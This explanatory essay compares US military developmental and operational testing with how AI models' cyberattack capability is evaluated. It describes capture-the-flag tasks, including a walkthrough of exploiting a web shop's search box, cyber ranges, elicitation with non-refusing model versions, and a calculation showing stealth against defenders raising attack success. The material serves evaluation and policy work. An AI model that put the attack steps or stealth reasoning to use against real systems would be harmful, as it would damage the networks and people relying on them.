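# Developmental and Operational Testing as a Model for Evaluating AI Cyberattack Capability

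## What the two kinds of testing are, and how AI cyber ability is measured

The United States Department of Defense tests new equipment in two main ways, called developmental testing and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers and government testers measure a system's technical performance during development and look for faults while they can still fix them. In operational testing, representative users work with the system in a realistic environment, and evaluators independent of the builder judge whether it works for its intended use. The department's guidebook on cybersecurity testing divides the work into six phases and moves much of it earlier in development, which testers call "shift left" because schedules run from left to right.

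AI developers and government institutes now test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers test in-house during training, outside groups test before release, and some monitoring takes place once customers have the model. This sequence looks much like the military's developmental and operational testing, but how far the similarity holds depends on what those two terms mean, and they are easy to misread.

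### One radio, tested both ways

The Manpack is a two-channel radio that General Dynamics built for the Army in the early 2010s. A soldier can carry it or mount it in a vehicle. Software called a waveform controls how it transmits. The two waveforms relevant here are SINCGARS, which the Army already used for voice in its older radios, and the newer Soldier Radio Waveform, which links radios into a network for voice and data.

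In September and October 2012 the Army tested the radio at its Electronic Proving Ground at Fort Huachuca, Arizona. With SINCGARS, the radio met its requirements for range, voice quality and completed calls, according to *JTRS HMS Manpack*, a report from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Nextgov's *Top Pentagon tester blasts JTRS manpack radio* (2012) describes the dispute that followed. The company claimed "exceptional" performance. The director, J. Michael Gilmore, replied in a memo that Fort Huachuca was a "benign" environment, that the tests there had found four new flaws, and that the radio still had to be proven at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where it had failed that spring. The company's president blamed that failure partly on radio noise at the range, and Gilmore answered that White Sands was closer to combat.

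A motorized infantry company had used the radio in the spring test. SINCGARS voice communication was so poor that the company's leaders used satellite text chat instead. Soldiers could accidentally erase the radio's settings and encryption, and restoring the radio took 20 to 25 minutes. The Army had also installed the radios badly in the company's armored vehicles, which weakened the radios' performance, and nobody had tried that installation in developmental testing.

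Reliability was a separate problem. The Army required an average of 477 hours between serious failures, but the most used waveform averaged 163. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of getting through $t$ hours without one is $e^{-t/M}$, where $M$ is the average time between failures. For a 72-hour mission, the requirement implies an 86 percent chance and the measured average about 64 percent (DOT&E printed 63). The average in the autumn test at Fort Huachuca was hardly better, at 177 hours. So even the benign test met some requirements and clearly missed another.

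Developmental tests found the radio's main faults before the operational test did. In 2011 the Army cut a 45-day developmental test to 8 days to get the radios to a user trial, and left SINCGARS out because it was not ready. In May 2012 the Pentagon's developmental testing office advised against proceeding to the operational test. The Army went ahead, and the radio failed for the reasons the office had given. Learning that a radio breaks down too often is expensive in an operational test, which in this case took a company of infantry and a missile range. DOT&E complained that operational testing kept revealing problems that developmental testing should have caught and fixed.

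The 2014 test better illustrates what only users can show. DOT&E's *Handheld, Manpack, Small Form Fit (HMS) AN/PRC-155 Manpack Radio* (2014) covers three 72-hour scenarios in which an infantry battalion and a cavalry troop fought a mock enemy. The SINCGARS range problem no longer appeared, but the newer waveform, which the infantry companies used for voice on foot, did not reach far enough. It runs at higher frequencies, which lose more power over distance and are weakened more by hills and other obstructions. It worked well for the cavalry, which had taller antennas on its vehicles and more radios close together. All three rifle company commanders, and all eight radio operators present at the final discussion, said they would not want to take the radio to combat. The short range was what physics predicts rather than a malfunction, but the waveform did not suit the way infantry fights on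 foot. The radios carried on foot had no recording instruments, so this finding rests mostly on what soldiers and observers reported, though the physics supports their reports.

### Definitions

Developmental testing is done to measure performance against technical goals and to find deficiencies in time to correct them. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) includes component tests, simulation and tests of whole engineered systems in the category.

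*Test and Evaluation* (1997), from Congress's audit arm, GAO (then the General Accounting Office), gives the legal definition of operational testing. It is a field test under realistic conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for combat use "by typical military users", and the evaluation of the results. "Effective" means roughly that a unit with the equipment can accomplish its mission. "Suitable" means that the unit can use and sustain the equipment in practice, which depends on reliability, maintenance, training, weight and supply. The Manpack of 2014 was effective in vehicles, ineffective on foot and unsuitable overall.

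The Department of Defense instruction *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets current policy across the services. It calls for testing a version of the system that represents what the military will field, with trained operators, including the people who defend its networks where applicable. The builder's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in real deployment. Users, equipment, defences and threats must be operationally representative, meaning close enough to real use for the results to carry over.

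In integrated testing, developmental and operational evaluators plan a shared test event together, then analyse its data separately and reach their own conclusions. One day on the range could give the Manpack's engineers their signal measurements and give operational evaluators evidence on whether a company commander could reach the platoons. For this to work, they need what the Defense Acquisition University's *Defense Acquisition Guidebook* calls the pedigree of the data, a record of which configuration the testers used and under what conditions. The 2024 instruction also requires operational testers to have a formal process for deciding which shared data they may count, and to re-examine older data if later hardware or software changes could have affected it. Integrated testing does not remove the need for a dedicated operational test.

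Follow-on operational testing is operational testing repeated after a system has entered service, though the military also uses the name for tests early in production. A Department of Defense instruction lists the usual reasons: someone has modified the system, its performance has declined, or it faces a new environment, mission or threat. Testers may also need to check that earlier faults have been fixed. The same instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of software-heavy and AI-enabled systems, and of any system whose adversaries change their cyber methods quickly.

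### Types of test, not organisations

The Defense Acquisition University tells readers of its older guidebook to take "developmental testing" and "operational testing" as "broad statements of the types of testing", regardless of who controls the test. A common mistake is to read the first as testing by the company and the second as testing by the government. Contractors, the government, or both can do developmental testing. For example, the Army ran the Fort Huachuca tests of the Manpack, all of which were developmental.

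According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Test & Evaluation Management Guide*, the Army Test and Evaluation Command manages both developmental and operational testing for the Army. It has separate parts for running operational tests and for evaluating systems, and it reports to the Army's leadership, not to the managers who buy the equipment.

The older guidebook counted contractor testing as developmental testing, but the 2024 instruction lists the two separately. The older, broader definition is more useful for AI because AI developers do so much of the testing themselves. Independence still matters, particularly for operational testing, but a test does not become operational because an outsider runs it. For example, an outside laboratory that measures a radio's range on an empty proving ground is doing developmental testing.

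Since the name on the door settles so little, it takes several questions to classify a test:

1. Who runs it? The builder, the buyer, or someone independent of both.
2. What is it for? Finding faults to fix, or judging whether the system does its job.
3. Which version do the testers have? An early prototype, or what users will actually get.
4. Who operates it? The engineers who know it best, or people like the eventual users.
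5. In what environment? A quiet proving ground, or one with realistic terrain, interference and opponents.
6. Which decision does it serve? A design change, a purchase, a release, or a change to something already in use.

A test can be operational in some respects and developmental in others. For example, it can have an independent evaluator but an artificial environment, or real users but an early prototype. Calling such a test "partly operational" is less informative than saying which features are operational and which are developmental.

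### Why Congress created the office in 1983

Before the 1970s each military service largely planned, ran and graded its own operational tests, and the testers often answered to the organisations developing the equipment. After criticism in the late 1960s, Congress required the Pentagon in 1971 to report operational test results, and the Pentagon told the services to set up test agencies independent of the developers. These changes were not enough, and GAO traces the creation of the director's office in 1983 to reports of conflicts of interest that had led to inadequate testing and to new systems that performed poorly in service.

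The National Research Council panel attributed the conflict to incentives. Program managers win promotion by getting their program to its next milestone, so they have reason to treat faults as something to fix later and to keep bad news from legislators who might delay or cancel the program. Congress had recognised this incentive to hide unfavourable data, and the panel called it a primary motivation for the new office. On this account, the conflict can arise even when everyone is honest, because a manager may sincerely believe that a fault is fixable and a legislator has no way to check.

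The military services' test agencies normally run the tests, while the director's office approves their plans for major programs, monitors the testing and reports separately to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. By law a major program may not go past limited early production until its initial operational test is complete. The director must then give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable.

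The office started poorly. In 1987, auditors found that it had often copied the services' own reports word for word. Ten years later, GAO looked at 13 weapon systems and concluded that the office's oversight had made realistic and thorough testing more likely. For example, the Army had made more than 50 design changes to the Javelin anti-tank missile since its first operational test, but argued that passing technical tests was enough assurance. The office insisted on another operational test and required soldiers to carry the missile a representative distance before firing it. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, which the Army redesigned.

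Service officials often thought such extra tests were unnecessary or unaffordable. The office cannot guarantee that only proven systems go into production. In October 2012, about a week after the Manpack's benign test ended with reliability still far short of the requirement, the Pentagon approved the purchase of 3,726 more. Staff cuts in 2025 have since reduced the office's capacity.

### How testers measure AI cyber ability

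The simplest tests of an AI model's cyber ability are question sets. The model answers multiple-choice or short written questions, for example about how a network protocol works or which line of a program contains a security flaw, and a script marks the answers. Question sets are easy to run and repeat, but they only measure knowledge, and a model that can explain how an attack works may still be unable to carry one out.

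Capture-the-flag tasks test whether a model can carry out a hack. The format comes from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, where only someone who exploits a flaw can read it. Suppose the target is a small web shop on a virtual machine, with the flag in a database table that customers cannot see. The shop's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. The model gets the shop's address and the goal. It has to notice the weakness, write a search term that makes the database return the hidden table, find the flag in the reply and submit it. Marking is an automatic check that the submitted string matches the flag. Other tasks involve breaking weak encryption or taking apart a compiled program. The player knows that a flaw exists and that somebody has solved the task, which a real attacker often does not know. Competitors also publish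 their solutions, so the answer may be in a model's training data.

A cyber range is larger. It is a closed network of simulated machines where testers can run attacks without harming real systems. The model might start with an ordinary employee's account on one computer and have to find other machines, steal a password, use it to get into a server and work its way to a protected database. Each step depends on the ones before. Testers can record how many steps the model completed as well as whether it reached the end. A range may also include an active defender, a person or program that detects and responds to the attack as it happens, though many ranges do not.

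In some tests, the model tries to find or exploit flaws in real software instead of targets built for the test. Other tests compare two groups of people attempting the same task, one with the model's help and one without. The difference between their results is the model's contribution.

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack anything, it needs a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Typically, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on a test machine and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop ends when the model submits a flag, gives up or runs out of budget. The usual limit is a token budget, the number of tokens (short chunks of text, often parts of words) the model may read and write during one attempt. With a small budget, the model may have to stop partway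 through an attack it could have finished with a larger one.

The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a task on 10 percent of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65 percent of the time. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether a real attacker could keep trying without getting caught.

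Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. It includes better prompts and tools, larger budgets and sometimes extra training. It also includes dealing with safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, such as refusals, filters and account checks. A model that refuses to attack a server may still be able to do it, so testers measuring ability often ask for a version that doesn't refuse. To find out what a customer could do, however, they need to test with the safeguards in place.

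Weak elicitation, such as a clumsy prompt or a small budget, makes a model look less capable of attack than it is, and therefore safer. A developer may like that result, much as a radio's builder has a motive to like an easy test, though the easy test overstates what the radio can do. A range without a defender may have the opposite effect, making the model look more dangerous than it would be against a guarded network.

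The third question, which version the testers have, requires more care with AI than with the Manpack. The system under test is everything whose performance the test measures, and for an AI agent that includes the model, its tools and its instructions. Developers save many checkpoints, which are versions of a model at particular points in its training, and testers may not receive the one that customers get. Even when two laboratories test the same checkpoint, they can get different scores without either making a mistake, because they use different scaffolds.

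The fourth question is even harder. Soldiers operate the Army's radios, and the Army knows roughly who its soldiers are. Most capture-the-flag and range tests have no human operator, because the scaffold passes the model's commands along. The eventual user could be a beginner with a chat window, a criminal group with its own tools, or a security team checking its own network, and a test that represents one of them may represent the others badly.

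## The cybersecurity test guidebook and the move to earlier testing

Security tests of military equipment follow the same broad order as the Manpack's tests, but the procedure is much more detailed. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020), which updates guidance from 2015, divides testing into six phases, of which the first four are developmental and the last two operational.

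The guidebook describes tests in which testers attack a military system, anything from a weapon to an accounting system, to see whether it can keep working. In tests of AI cyber ability, the model being tested does the attacking. The guidebook is therefore more useful for deciding how to order tests and pass on their results than for deciding what to measure.

### Phases 1 and 2: deciding what to test

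In phase 1, a working group establishes what the system has to withstand. It starts from the requirements documents, the plan for how units will use the system, intelligence on likely attackers, and the results of any earlier security tests. The group includes engineers, intelligence specialists, developmental and operational testers, and people who operate and maintain such equipment.

Some of the requirements are security standards, such as controls on who can log in, which an assessor can check one by one. Others concern survivability (preventing attacks, limiting their effects and recovering) or resilience (continuing the mission after losing data or connections). The guidebook describes compliance with the standards as "necessary but not sufficient", because a system can have every control in place and still fail under attack. For example, an intrusion detector doesn't help if it fails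 to log the attempt or if the operators don't recognise what they are seeing.

The group has to write each requirement so that it is measurable. For example, if a mission needs reliable navigation data within 30 minutes of its start, the navigation components must be able to recover in time to provide it. Phase 1 produces the list of requirements, a test strategy (who will test what, where and how), and the testing tasks for the contract.

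In phase 2, testers map the attack surface, meaning every point where an attacker could get in. They work from the phase 1 list, design documents, wiring diagrams, hardware and software inventories, and threat reports. The Department of Defense guidebook illustrates this with an invented mobile navigation system. The system's storage module has a drive for removable media, its network switch has a wireless interface, and its software updates arrive on physical media or from a website, so a tampered update could carry malicious code. Ports that nobody uses in normal operation are also part of the attack surface.

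The group then works out which parts the mission depends on and how an attacker might reach them. It traces the attack through the guidebook's "kill chain", a sequence of steps that runs from preparation through gaining access and spreading to causing an effect. In the navigation system, a technician's infected drive might bring malicious code into the storage module, and the code might then spread to the processing module and corrupt the maps there. The group ranks the attack surface by its estimates of how likely each attack is and how much it would harm the mission. It can do much of this before there is any hardware to test, in a tabletop exercise where people play the attackers on paper.

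One program reported that its tabletop exercise had identified 22 attack routes that scanning tools could not have found, of which seven had a high impact on the mission, three were medium risk and 12 were low risk. A tabletop exercise only produces suspicions, so the program used a cyber range to test whether the high-risk attacks were technically feasible. It then fixed the confirmed problems early in development. The account doesn't give the number of high-risk routes that proved feasible, so it is better evidence that the exercise helped focus the testing than that its predictions were accurate.

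Phase 2 ends with a report on the attack surface, the ranking and the known weaknesses. Designers also use the report, since removing an unnecessary port may be easier than defending it. Testers repeat phases 1 and 2 before later tests and after any significant change to the design, the threat or the operating environment. The guidebook states twice that these phases "should not be skipped!" This suggests that programs in a hurry are tempted to leave them out.

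### Phases 3 and 4: attacking the system and fixing it

Phase 3 is a cooperative search for vulnerabilities. The testers work openly with the developers, and they have the attack surface report, the contractor's own test results and whatever access to the system they need. The contractor tests small components first, then combinations of them, and eventually the whole system. After delivery, government testers run their own tests.

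The work includes checking configurations, examining software and scanning for known flaws. Later, testers do penetration testing, in which they try to combine several weaknesses to get more access than any one would give. After the developers fix a flaw, the testers try again. The process produces reports, a record of which vulnerabilities the developers have fixed, reduced or left alone, and an updated assessment of the risk to the mission.

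Cooperation also helps the defenders. When they know an attack is under way, they can adjust their detection tools to catch it and learn what it looks like. In an unannounced test, they first have to decide whether they are looking at an attack, a maintenance problem or a harmless oddity.

In phase 4, testers imitate the attackers that intelligence reports describe. They start with the current threat assessment, a stable version of the system and all the security results so far, including the list of unfixed flaws. They try to find unknown flaws and learn what an attacker could do with these and the known ones. Suppose phase 3 showed that the navigation system's media drive accepts files it should reject. A phase 4 team might use the drive to corrupt the maps, see whether the crew notices, and time how long it takes to restore trustworthy maps.

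The Department of Defense guidebook favours test environments that the team can damage and then restore quickly. On a network that other people depend on, the team must follow tighter rules, which makes the test less thorough. Testers can make small configuration changes between runs, but larger faults go back to the contractor, so the contract must require the contractor to address them.

The contractor should run adversarial tests, with government testers taking part, before delivering the system. The government then runs its own. At least one such test should come before the decision to start production. Phase 4 produces a report on what the attackers achieved, recommended corrections, and an evaluation of whether the system is ready for operational testing.

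### What changes between phases 4 and 5

Phases 5 and 6 again use cooperative testing, then adversarial testing. In phase 5, testers scan the system, attempt penetration, check access controls, inspect the site, interview staff and review data from earlier tests. This phase need not be a separate event. Its report covers the remaining vulnerabilities, and the program adds a plan for fixing the major ones and explains how those that can't be fixed affect operations.

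In phase 6, a "red team" of testers acting as the enemy attacks a unit using the system. The team has the phase 5 report and approved rules of engagement, and the unit's operators have finished their training. If the test uses the military's own network, the National Security Agency must have certified the team and US Cyber Command must have accredited it. Evaluators assess whether the unit can still complete its mission and whether its defenders detect the attack, respond and recover. The help desk, training and manuals count as part of the system. The resulting operational evaluation informs the decision on full production.

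Phase 4 already has realistic attackers and, where possible, real users, so the step to phase 5 is smaller than the labels suggest. The questions used earlier to classify tests show what does change:

| Question | Phase 4 | Phases 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it? | The contractor, then the government, with the program's chief developmental tester in the lead | The service's operational test agency |
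| What is it for? | Finding unknown faults and the harm they could do | Judging whether a unit can do its job under attack |
| Which version? | A stable version that testers can adjust between runs | One that represents what the military will produce |
| Who operates it? | Users and defenders, where possible | The intended operators, with their defenders |
| In what environment? | Usually a cyber range or another isolated network | An operationally representative one |
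| Which decision does it serve? | Design changes, permission to operate, the start of production | Production and deployment |

The biggest change between phases 4 and 5 is who is responsible for evaluating the system. Through phase 4, the chief developmental tester submits the evaluation to the program manager, who has a schedule to keep. From phase 5 on, the operational test agency plans the test and reports the results.

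The operational testers receive the analyses from phases 1 and 2, every developmental test result (including the contractor's), the latest assessment of risk to the mission, and evidence of which faults the program has fixed. The working group sets exit criteria that require the program to show it has dealt with the high-risk faults that would prevent the system from accomplishing its mission.

A program can enter operational testing with unrepaired faults if it documents them, so reaching phase 5 does not show that a system is secure.

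According to the Department of Defense, which of these results operational evaluators may use depends on the question they want to answer. A laboratory result on an encryption module might still apply if the module hasn't changed. A laboratory test without defenders can't show whether defenders would have noticed an intrusion, even if the attacks were realistic.

Phase 5 should come early enough for the program to fix the problems found, but late enough that the findings are still accurate when the red team starts phase 6. The red team uses those findings in its reconnaissance, which saves time in a short test but makes the test a poor measure of how long a real attacker would need to find a way in.

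### Where "shift left" came from

Stephen Hutchison, then the Pentagon's top developmental testing official, originated the "shift left" initiative, according to Federal News Network. It was introduced in fiscal year 2012, according to Pentagon slides on the website of NDIA, a defence industry association. The slides list its first three areas as cybersecurity, interoperability and "mission context", which roughly means whether the system suits its users' work. All three depend heavily on early design choices. Hutchison's successor, David Brown, told Federal News Network that "you can't test interoperability features in at the end".

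Hutchison also objected to how narrow developmental tests were. In *Test Evaluation Myths and Misconceptions*, Hutchison (2015) called the belief that developmental testing is purely technical and doesn't involve users "T&E malpractice", and blamed it for many of the problems that programs discover in operational testing. If testers check only the contract's specifications, testing earlier will show sooner whether the contractor met them, but testers may still miss that the system is the wrong one or doesn't work as soldiers will use it. For example, nobody had tried the Manpack's bad vehicle installation before the operational test. On Hutchison's view, running the same narrow tests earlier would not have helped much.

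The Department of Defense guidebook applies these ideas by bringing in testers shortly after a program begins, before the decision to start full development. At that point they can object to a requirement that nobody could measure, or to an exposed connection before it is built. Operational testers should take part too, so that they see the system before its design is finished.

Early advice is of limited use if the contractor doesn't have to act on it. The guidebook warns that the contractor "will build and test to the requirements only". It recommends that the contract cover security testing of components and the whole system, reporting of results, repairs, retesting and access for government testers. Suppliers of critical parts should face similar demands. Without such terms, the government may have to negotiate and pay extra for repairs to flaws its own testers find.

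By 2021 the Pentagon required some of this early analysis, including risk assessments such as the phase 2 tabletop exercise (Standard, 2021). Standard, a Pentagon official responsible for cyber testing, described these assessments as essential for deciding what to test and expected them to help developers and operational users as well as testers.

Earlier cyber testing was still a priority for the Pentagon's developmental testing office in fiscal year 2022, according to DTE&A's *About the Office of Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments*. A briefing by O'Hara (2025) presented "Shift Left" as a 2024 policy update from the operational test office, about 12 years after the developmental testers introduced the idea.

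### How good is the evidence that late testing costs more?

The usual argument is that late repairs cost more because there is more to undo. Removing a risky connection may mean changing a drawing if the design isn't final, but once production has started, it may mean redesigning a part, repeating tests that depended on it and modifying equipment already issued to units.

The most concrete case in the Department of Defense guidebook is a program that had scheduled a large phase 3 test a few months before phase 4, with operational testing the following year. The program expected to be nearly ready to submit its authorization paperwork. The test found vulnerabilities that the program's compliance checks had missed, and the program manager postponed phase 4 so the developers could correct the design.

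The delay cost money but didn't require a new contract. The developer compared this cost with that of making the same repairs after operational testing, when the system would have been reaching its users. The program concluded that waiting would have been significantly more expensive. The program also expected the authorizing official to refuse permission to operate if the flaws remained.

This evidence is useful but limited. The account gives no amounts, the cost of waiting is the developer's estimate of something that never happened, and whoever chose it for the guidebook had a reason to pick a success. The test also took place fairly late in development, so the account supports finding faults before operational testing but doesn't show how much a program would gain by starting years earlier.

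Other sources also support earlier testing. Werner, Arndt and Anyanhun, one of them from the operational test office, say in a briefing that problems found in testing significantly affect how long programs take. O'Hara lists cheaper repairs, better performance and faster development as benefits of testing earlier. These judgments deserve some weight because they come from people who see many programs, but they aren't measurements of the savings.

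A simple calculation shows what such measurements would need to cover. Let $t$ be the cost of an extra early test, $p$ the chance that it reveals a fault that would otherwise surface later, $c_e$ the cost of fixing the fault early and $c_l$ the cost of fixing it late. On cost alone, the early test is worth running when

$$p\,(c_l - c_e) > t.$$

The program's experience suggests that $c_l$ is larger than $c_e$. That doesn't justify every early test, because $p$ can be small when the prototype lacks the parts that matter or the design is about to change. A tabletop exercise is easy to justify early because it is cheap and needs no hardware. A full adversarial test on a cyber range is expensive and usually makes more sense once there is a stable system to attack. The guidebook's order roughly matches this reasoning, with analysis first, component tests next and full attacks later.

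### From numbered phases to a repeating cycle

The 2020 guidebook covered both developmental and operational testing, but in 2025 the guidance split in two. The operational test office published the *Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook* in February. In July, *Assessing DoD Mission Resilience* (Standard, 2025) introduced Version 3 of the older guidebook, now devoted to developmental testing. Its core ideas are familiar from phases 1 and 2. A working group plans the tests, using threat assessments, the attack surface and the risks to the mission to decide what to cover.

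Developmental cyber testing gained more authority on 25 February 2026, when *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect as Manual 5000.103 of the Department of War, the new name for the Department of Defense. Unlike a guidebook, which gives advice, the manual assigns responsibilities and prescribes procedures. An under secretary must approve exceptions for the most closely watched programs. The military services and defense agencies must also require developmental cyber testing before every decision to authorize a system, throughout the system's life.

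The manual organises the work as a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. Suppose the contractor changes the software in the navigation system's storage module:

1. **Planning.** The working group checks whether the change opens new routes of attack, decides what to test and makes sure that the contract covers it.
2. **Preparing.** Testers write a detailed plan, arrange the range and the tools, and hold a review to confirm that everyone is ready.
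3. **Executing.** The team attacks the module and records what happens.
4. **Evaluating.** Analysts work out what the results mean for the mission, for example whether the crew could recover its maps in time.
5. **Reporting.** The findings go to the engineers who have to fix the faults and to the officials who have to accept or reject the remaining risk.

After the repair, the cycle starts again. It can begin in early research, before there is a formal program to buy anything, and it repeats when a system already in service changes.

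The Department of War also allows some overlap between phases 3 and 4. In "purple team testing", testers may use cooperative and adversarial methods in the same planned test, as long as they keep one from interfering with the other. The attackers can then explain a successful intrusion to the defenders without waiting for a later phase.

The manual requires testers to be properly qualified and independent of the system's development. It counts tests by the contractor as well as by the government, so a contractor's security team could apparently meet the independence requirement if it had no part in developing the system. Such a team can find problems the developers missed, but it still works for a company that wants to sell the product. The manual also provides for joint contractor and government testing where appropriate, which lets the government see how the contractor tests.

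Developmental cyber testing "does not replace" operational testing, no matter how many times a program repeats the cycle. The manual keeps a final operational test, which some reformers would like to blend into a continuous process.

### Should there still be a separate final test?

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, wrote its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) at the request of Congress. The report keeps the distinction between developmental and operational testing, but recommends replacing a process built around individual purchases with continuous development, continuous testing and continuous assessment of what adversaries can do.

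Part of the board's reasoning is that people learn important things about a system by training with it and using it after formal testing has ended, and a process that stops at the final test makes poor use of what they learn. Software updates and changing threats make this problem worse. If developers update a system every month, an operational test from last year describes a version that nobody uses now. The board looked at AI alongside hypersonic and directed-energy weapons and concluded that test methods need to mature in parallel with such technologies.

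All of this is compatible with keeping the final test. Congress had asked the board to assess several options, including a single office to oversee both kinds of testing, but one office could still require two separate judgments. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* proposes a more limited reform, in which validated developmental evidence would count toward operational findings earlier in a system's life. Evaluators could then spend less of the final test repeating measurements they already trust. Its proposal still requires rigorous and independent testing.

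The best technical argument for keeping a separate test is that repeating the same attacks after repairs makes a system look more secure than it is. Suppose a system has 20 exploitable flaws. Testers find 15, and the developers fix all 15. Every original attack now fails, which shows that the repairs worked, but five flaws remain and the repairs may have added others. For a fairer estimate of the whole system's security, someone has to try new attacks on the version the military will use.

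Testers who have advised on a design for years know the system well, which helps them find faults, but they may grow attached to choices they recommended. A continuous process also gives program managers more room to put off fixing faults, because there is always another cycle, and they may never have to decide whether the system is good enough. A separate test forces that decision if the evaluators don't answer to the program manager and someone in authority is prepared to act on the result.

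These arguments support an independent final judgment more than they support saving realistic testing for the end. If the red team in phase 6 is the first to attack the complete system with real users, that testing comes far too late. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a stronger arrangement, in which operational testers help with early planning and reuse whatever data is good enough, but still run their own test and write their own report. For a system that changes every month, the evaluators would also need a rule for which updates are large enough to require a new test.

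One difficulty with early involvement is money. Defense Daily reported that Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, acknowledged "some tension" over the issue but thought cooperation between his office and the two testing offices would resolve it. He let program managers decide how much to spend on operational assessments, which are early evaluations by operational testers, based on what they expected to learn. The guidebook similarly has operational test agencies join phases 1 and 2 "when funded by the Program Office". Program managers therefore have a say in how early the independent testers get involved, even though they may be the people who least want to hear bad news.

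## How the US military tests its own offensive cyber tools

The 2020 guidebook and the 2026 manual cover equipment that has to survive an attack. The US military tests the software it builds to attack networks under separate rules, set out in the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), or Instruction 3600.03. The instruction took effect on July 15, 2026 and replaced a 2022 version. It is a closer comparison for tests of AI cyber ability because in both cases the system under test is the attacker.

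### Which tools the instruction covers

An "effect" here is what an attack does to its target, such as slowing, interrupting or destroying a service. An "enabling capability" helps attackers produce an effect by getting them into a network or collecting information about it. The instruction covers both, along with the platforms operators use to plan, launch and monitor attacks.

It doesn't apply to the National Security Agency's testing of its own signals intelligence tools, and it generally leaves out activities under the laws that govern intelligence work rather than military operations. Two nearly identical programs can therefore fall under different test rules if one is for spying and the other is for preparing an attack.

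Attack tools need defensive testing too, because the quality of the attacks hardly matters if an enemy can break into the platform that launches them. The Department of War's *Operational Resilience in Cyberspace* describes developmental cyber testing as a requirement for all the department's systems, and the instruction also lists cybersecurity among the things to test.

### Developmental and operational tests of an attack tool

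One hypothetical tool is a program that operators plant on a server at an enemy port. On command, it stops the software that schedules cargo.

Developmental tests would check whether the program installs on that type of server, survives a restart, stops the scheduling software and leaves everything else running. The builder or the government can run these tests, as with other equipment. Operational tests would check whether a trained cyber team, using the military's own attack platform and possibly outdated intelligence, can stop the cargo when a commander needs it stopped.

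The Department of War requires testing of offensive cyber tools during research and development and again before anyone uses them in an operation. Testers should combine developmental and operational testing into integrated tests when practical. Otherwise, they should coordinate the two and share data. The results go to combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct operations in a region or in a field such as cyberspace. They need to know whether a tool works as designed and whether it will meet the mission's requirements.

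Each military service or agency names an organisation to lead this testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees programs on the office's list, as usual. Cyber Command, a major user of the tools, leads in setting the "critical operational issues", the main questions that operational testing has to answer. A working group maintains common test standards, so that an Army team can rely on the Air Force's results without repeating the tests.

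Evaluators must be able to judge the tool independently. They must determine whether it meets its technical requirements and document the conditions under which it would fail its mission. For the port tool, they might report that it fails if the port has installed a recent update. For an AI model, evaluators would list the kinds of network and defence that stop it, which is more useful to a defender than a single success rate.

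Testers can't rehearse an attack on the enemy's actual port. They can use the National Cyber Range Complex, which provides closed test networks at no cost, but a copy of the port is only as accurate as the intelligence used to build it. Combatant commanders are supposed to help by giving testers access to realistic environments, threats and personnel. Building a realistic test is harder for AI evaluators, because they don't know which networks a model's users will attack.

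The instruction shows what the military thinks it should test, but actual testing fell well short of it in fiscal year 2025, when the 2022 version applied. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* covers the set of platforms, tools and sensors that Cyber Command is assembling for offensive and defensive operations. Nobody ran an operational test of the whole set that year. Individual parts had limited operational tests, and most of the testing concerned how well they withstand attack. The services' test agencies couldn't keep up with the constantly changing software, and the services fielded several capabilities without sufficient testing.

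### What the testers are supposed to measure

The instruction has a table of 26 "test considerations". Many of them, such as availability, maintainability and training, would also apply to a truck. The detailed standards and metrics are in a guidebook that only authorised people can read, so the public can see what testers should consider but not what counts as a good result.

The table also shows where testers might observe each property. "Red space" means networks an adversary owns or controls, "blue space" means networks the United States and its partners protect, and "gray space" is nearly everything else. The seven considerations below are the most relevant to AI. The last column is a judgment based on common test formats (question sets, capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges), not a count of published evaluations.

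| Consideration | Question about the port tool | Where testers might observe it | Do AI cyber evaluations measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Does it stop the scheduling software? | Everywhere | Commonly |
| Reliability | Does it do so every time? | Everywhere | Partly, through repeated attempts |
| Detectability | Would the port's staff notice it? | Gray and red space | Seldom |
| Attribution | Could they work out who sent it? | Blue, gray and red space | Seldom |
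| Collateral damage | What else would it disrupt? | Blue, gray and red space | Seldom |
| Misuse | Could someone use it improperly? | Everywhere | Commonly, in separate tests of safeguards |
| Co-optability | Could others take it over or reuse it, and how easily? | Blue, gray and red space | Partly, in separate tests |

A captured flag or a completed step on a range measures performance. Repeating the task gives some idea of reliability, but a model may try a different method on every attempt, while the port tool follows the same instructions each time. Two models with the same success rate can fail for different reasons, so testers learn more if they also record what went wrong.

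**Detectability and attribution.** On a range with no active defender, a model can make any amount of noise without being penalised. Let $p$ be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $d$ the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker caught and permanently shut out. If attempts are independent and the attacker can keep trying, the chance of eventually succeeding is

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-d)}.$$

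With $p = 0.1$ and no defender, the attacker eventually succeeds. If a defender catches half of the failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success drops to 18 percent. If the defender catches only a tenth of them, the chance is 53 percent. Doubling $p$ to 0.2 against the defender who catches half raises the chance from 18 to 33 percent. In this example, becoming stealthier helps the attacker more than becoming twice as skilled, and a test without a defender would not show this difference.

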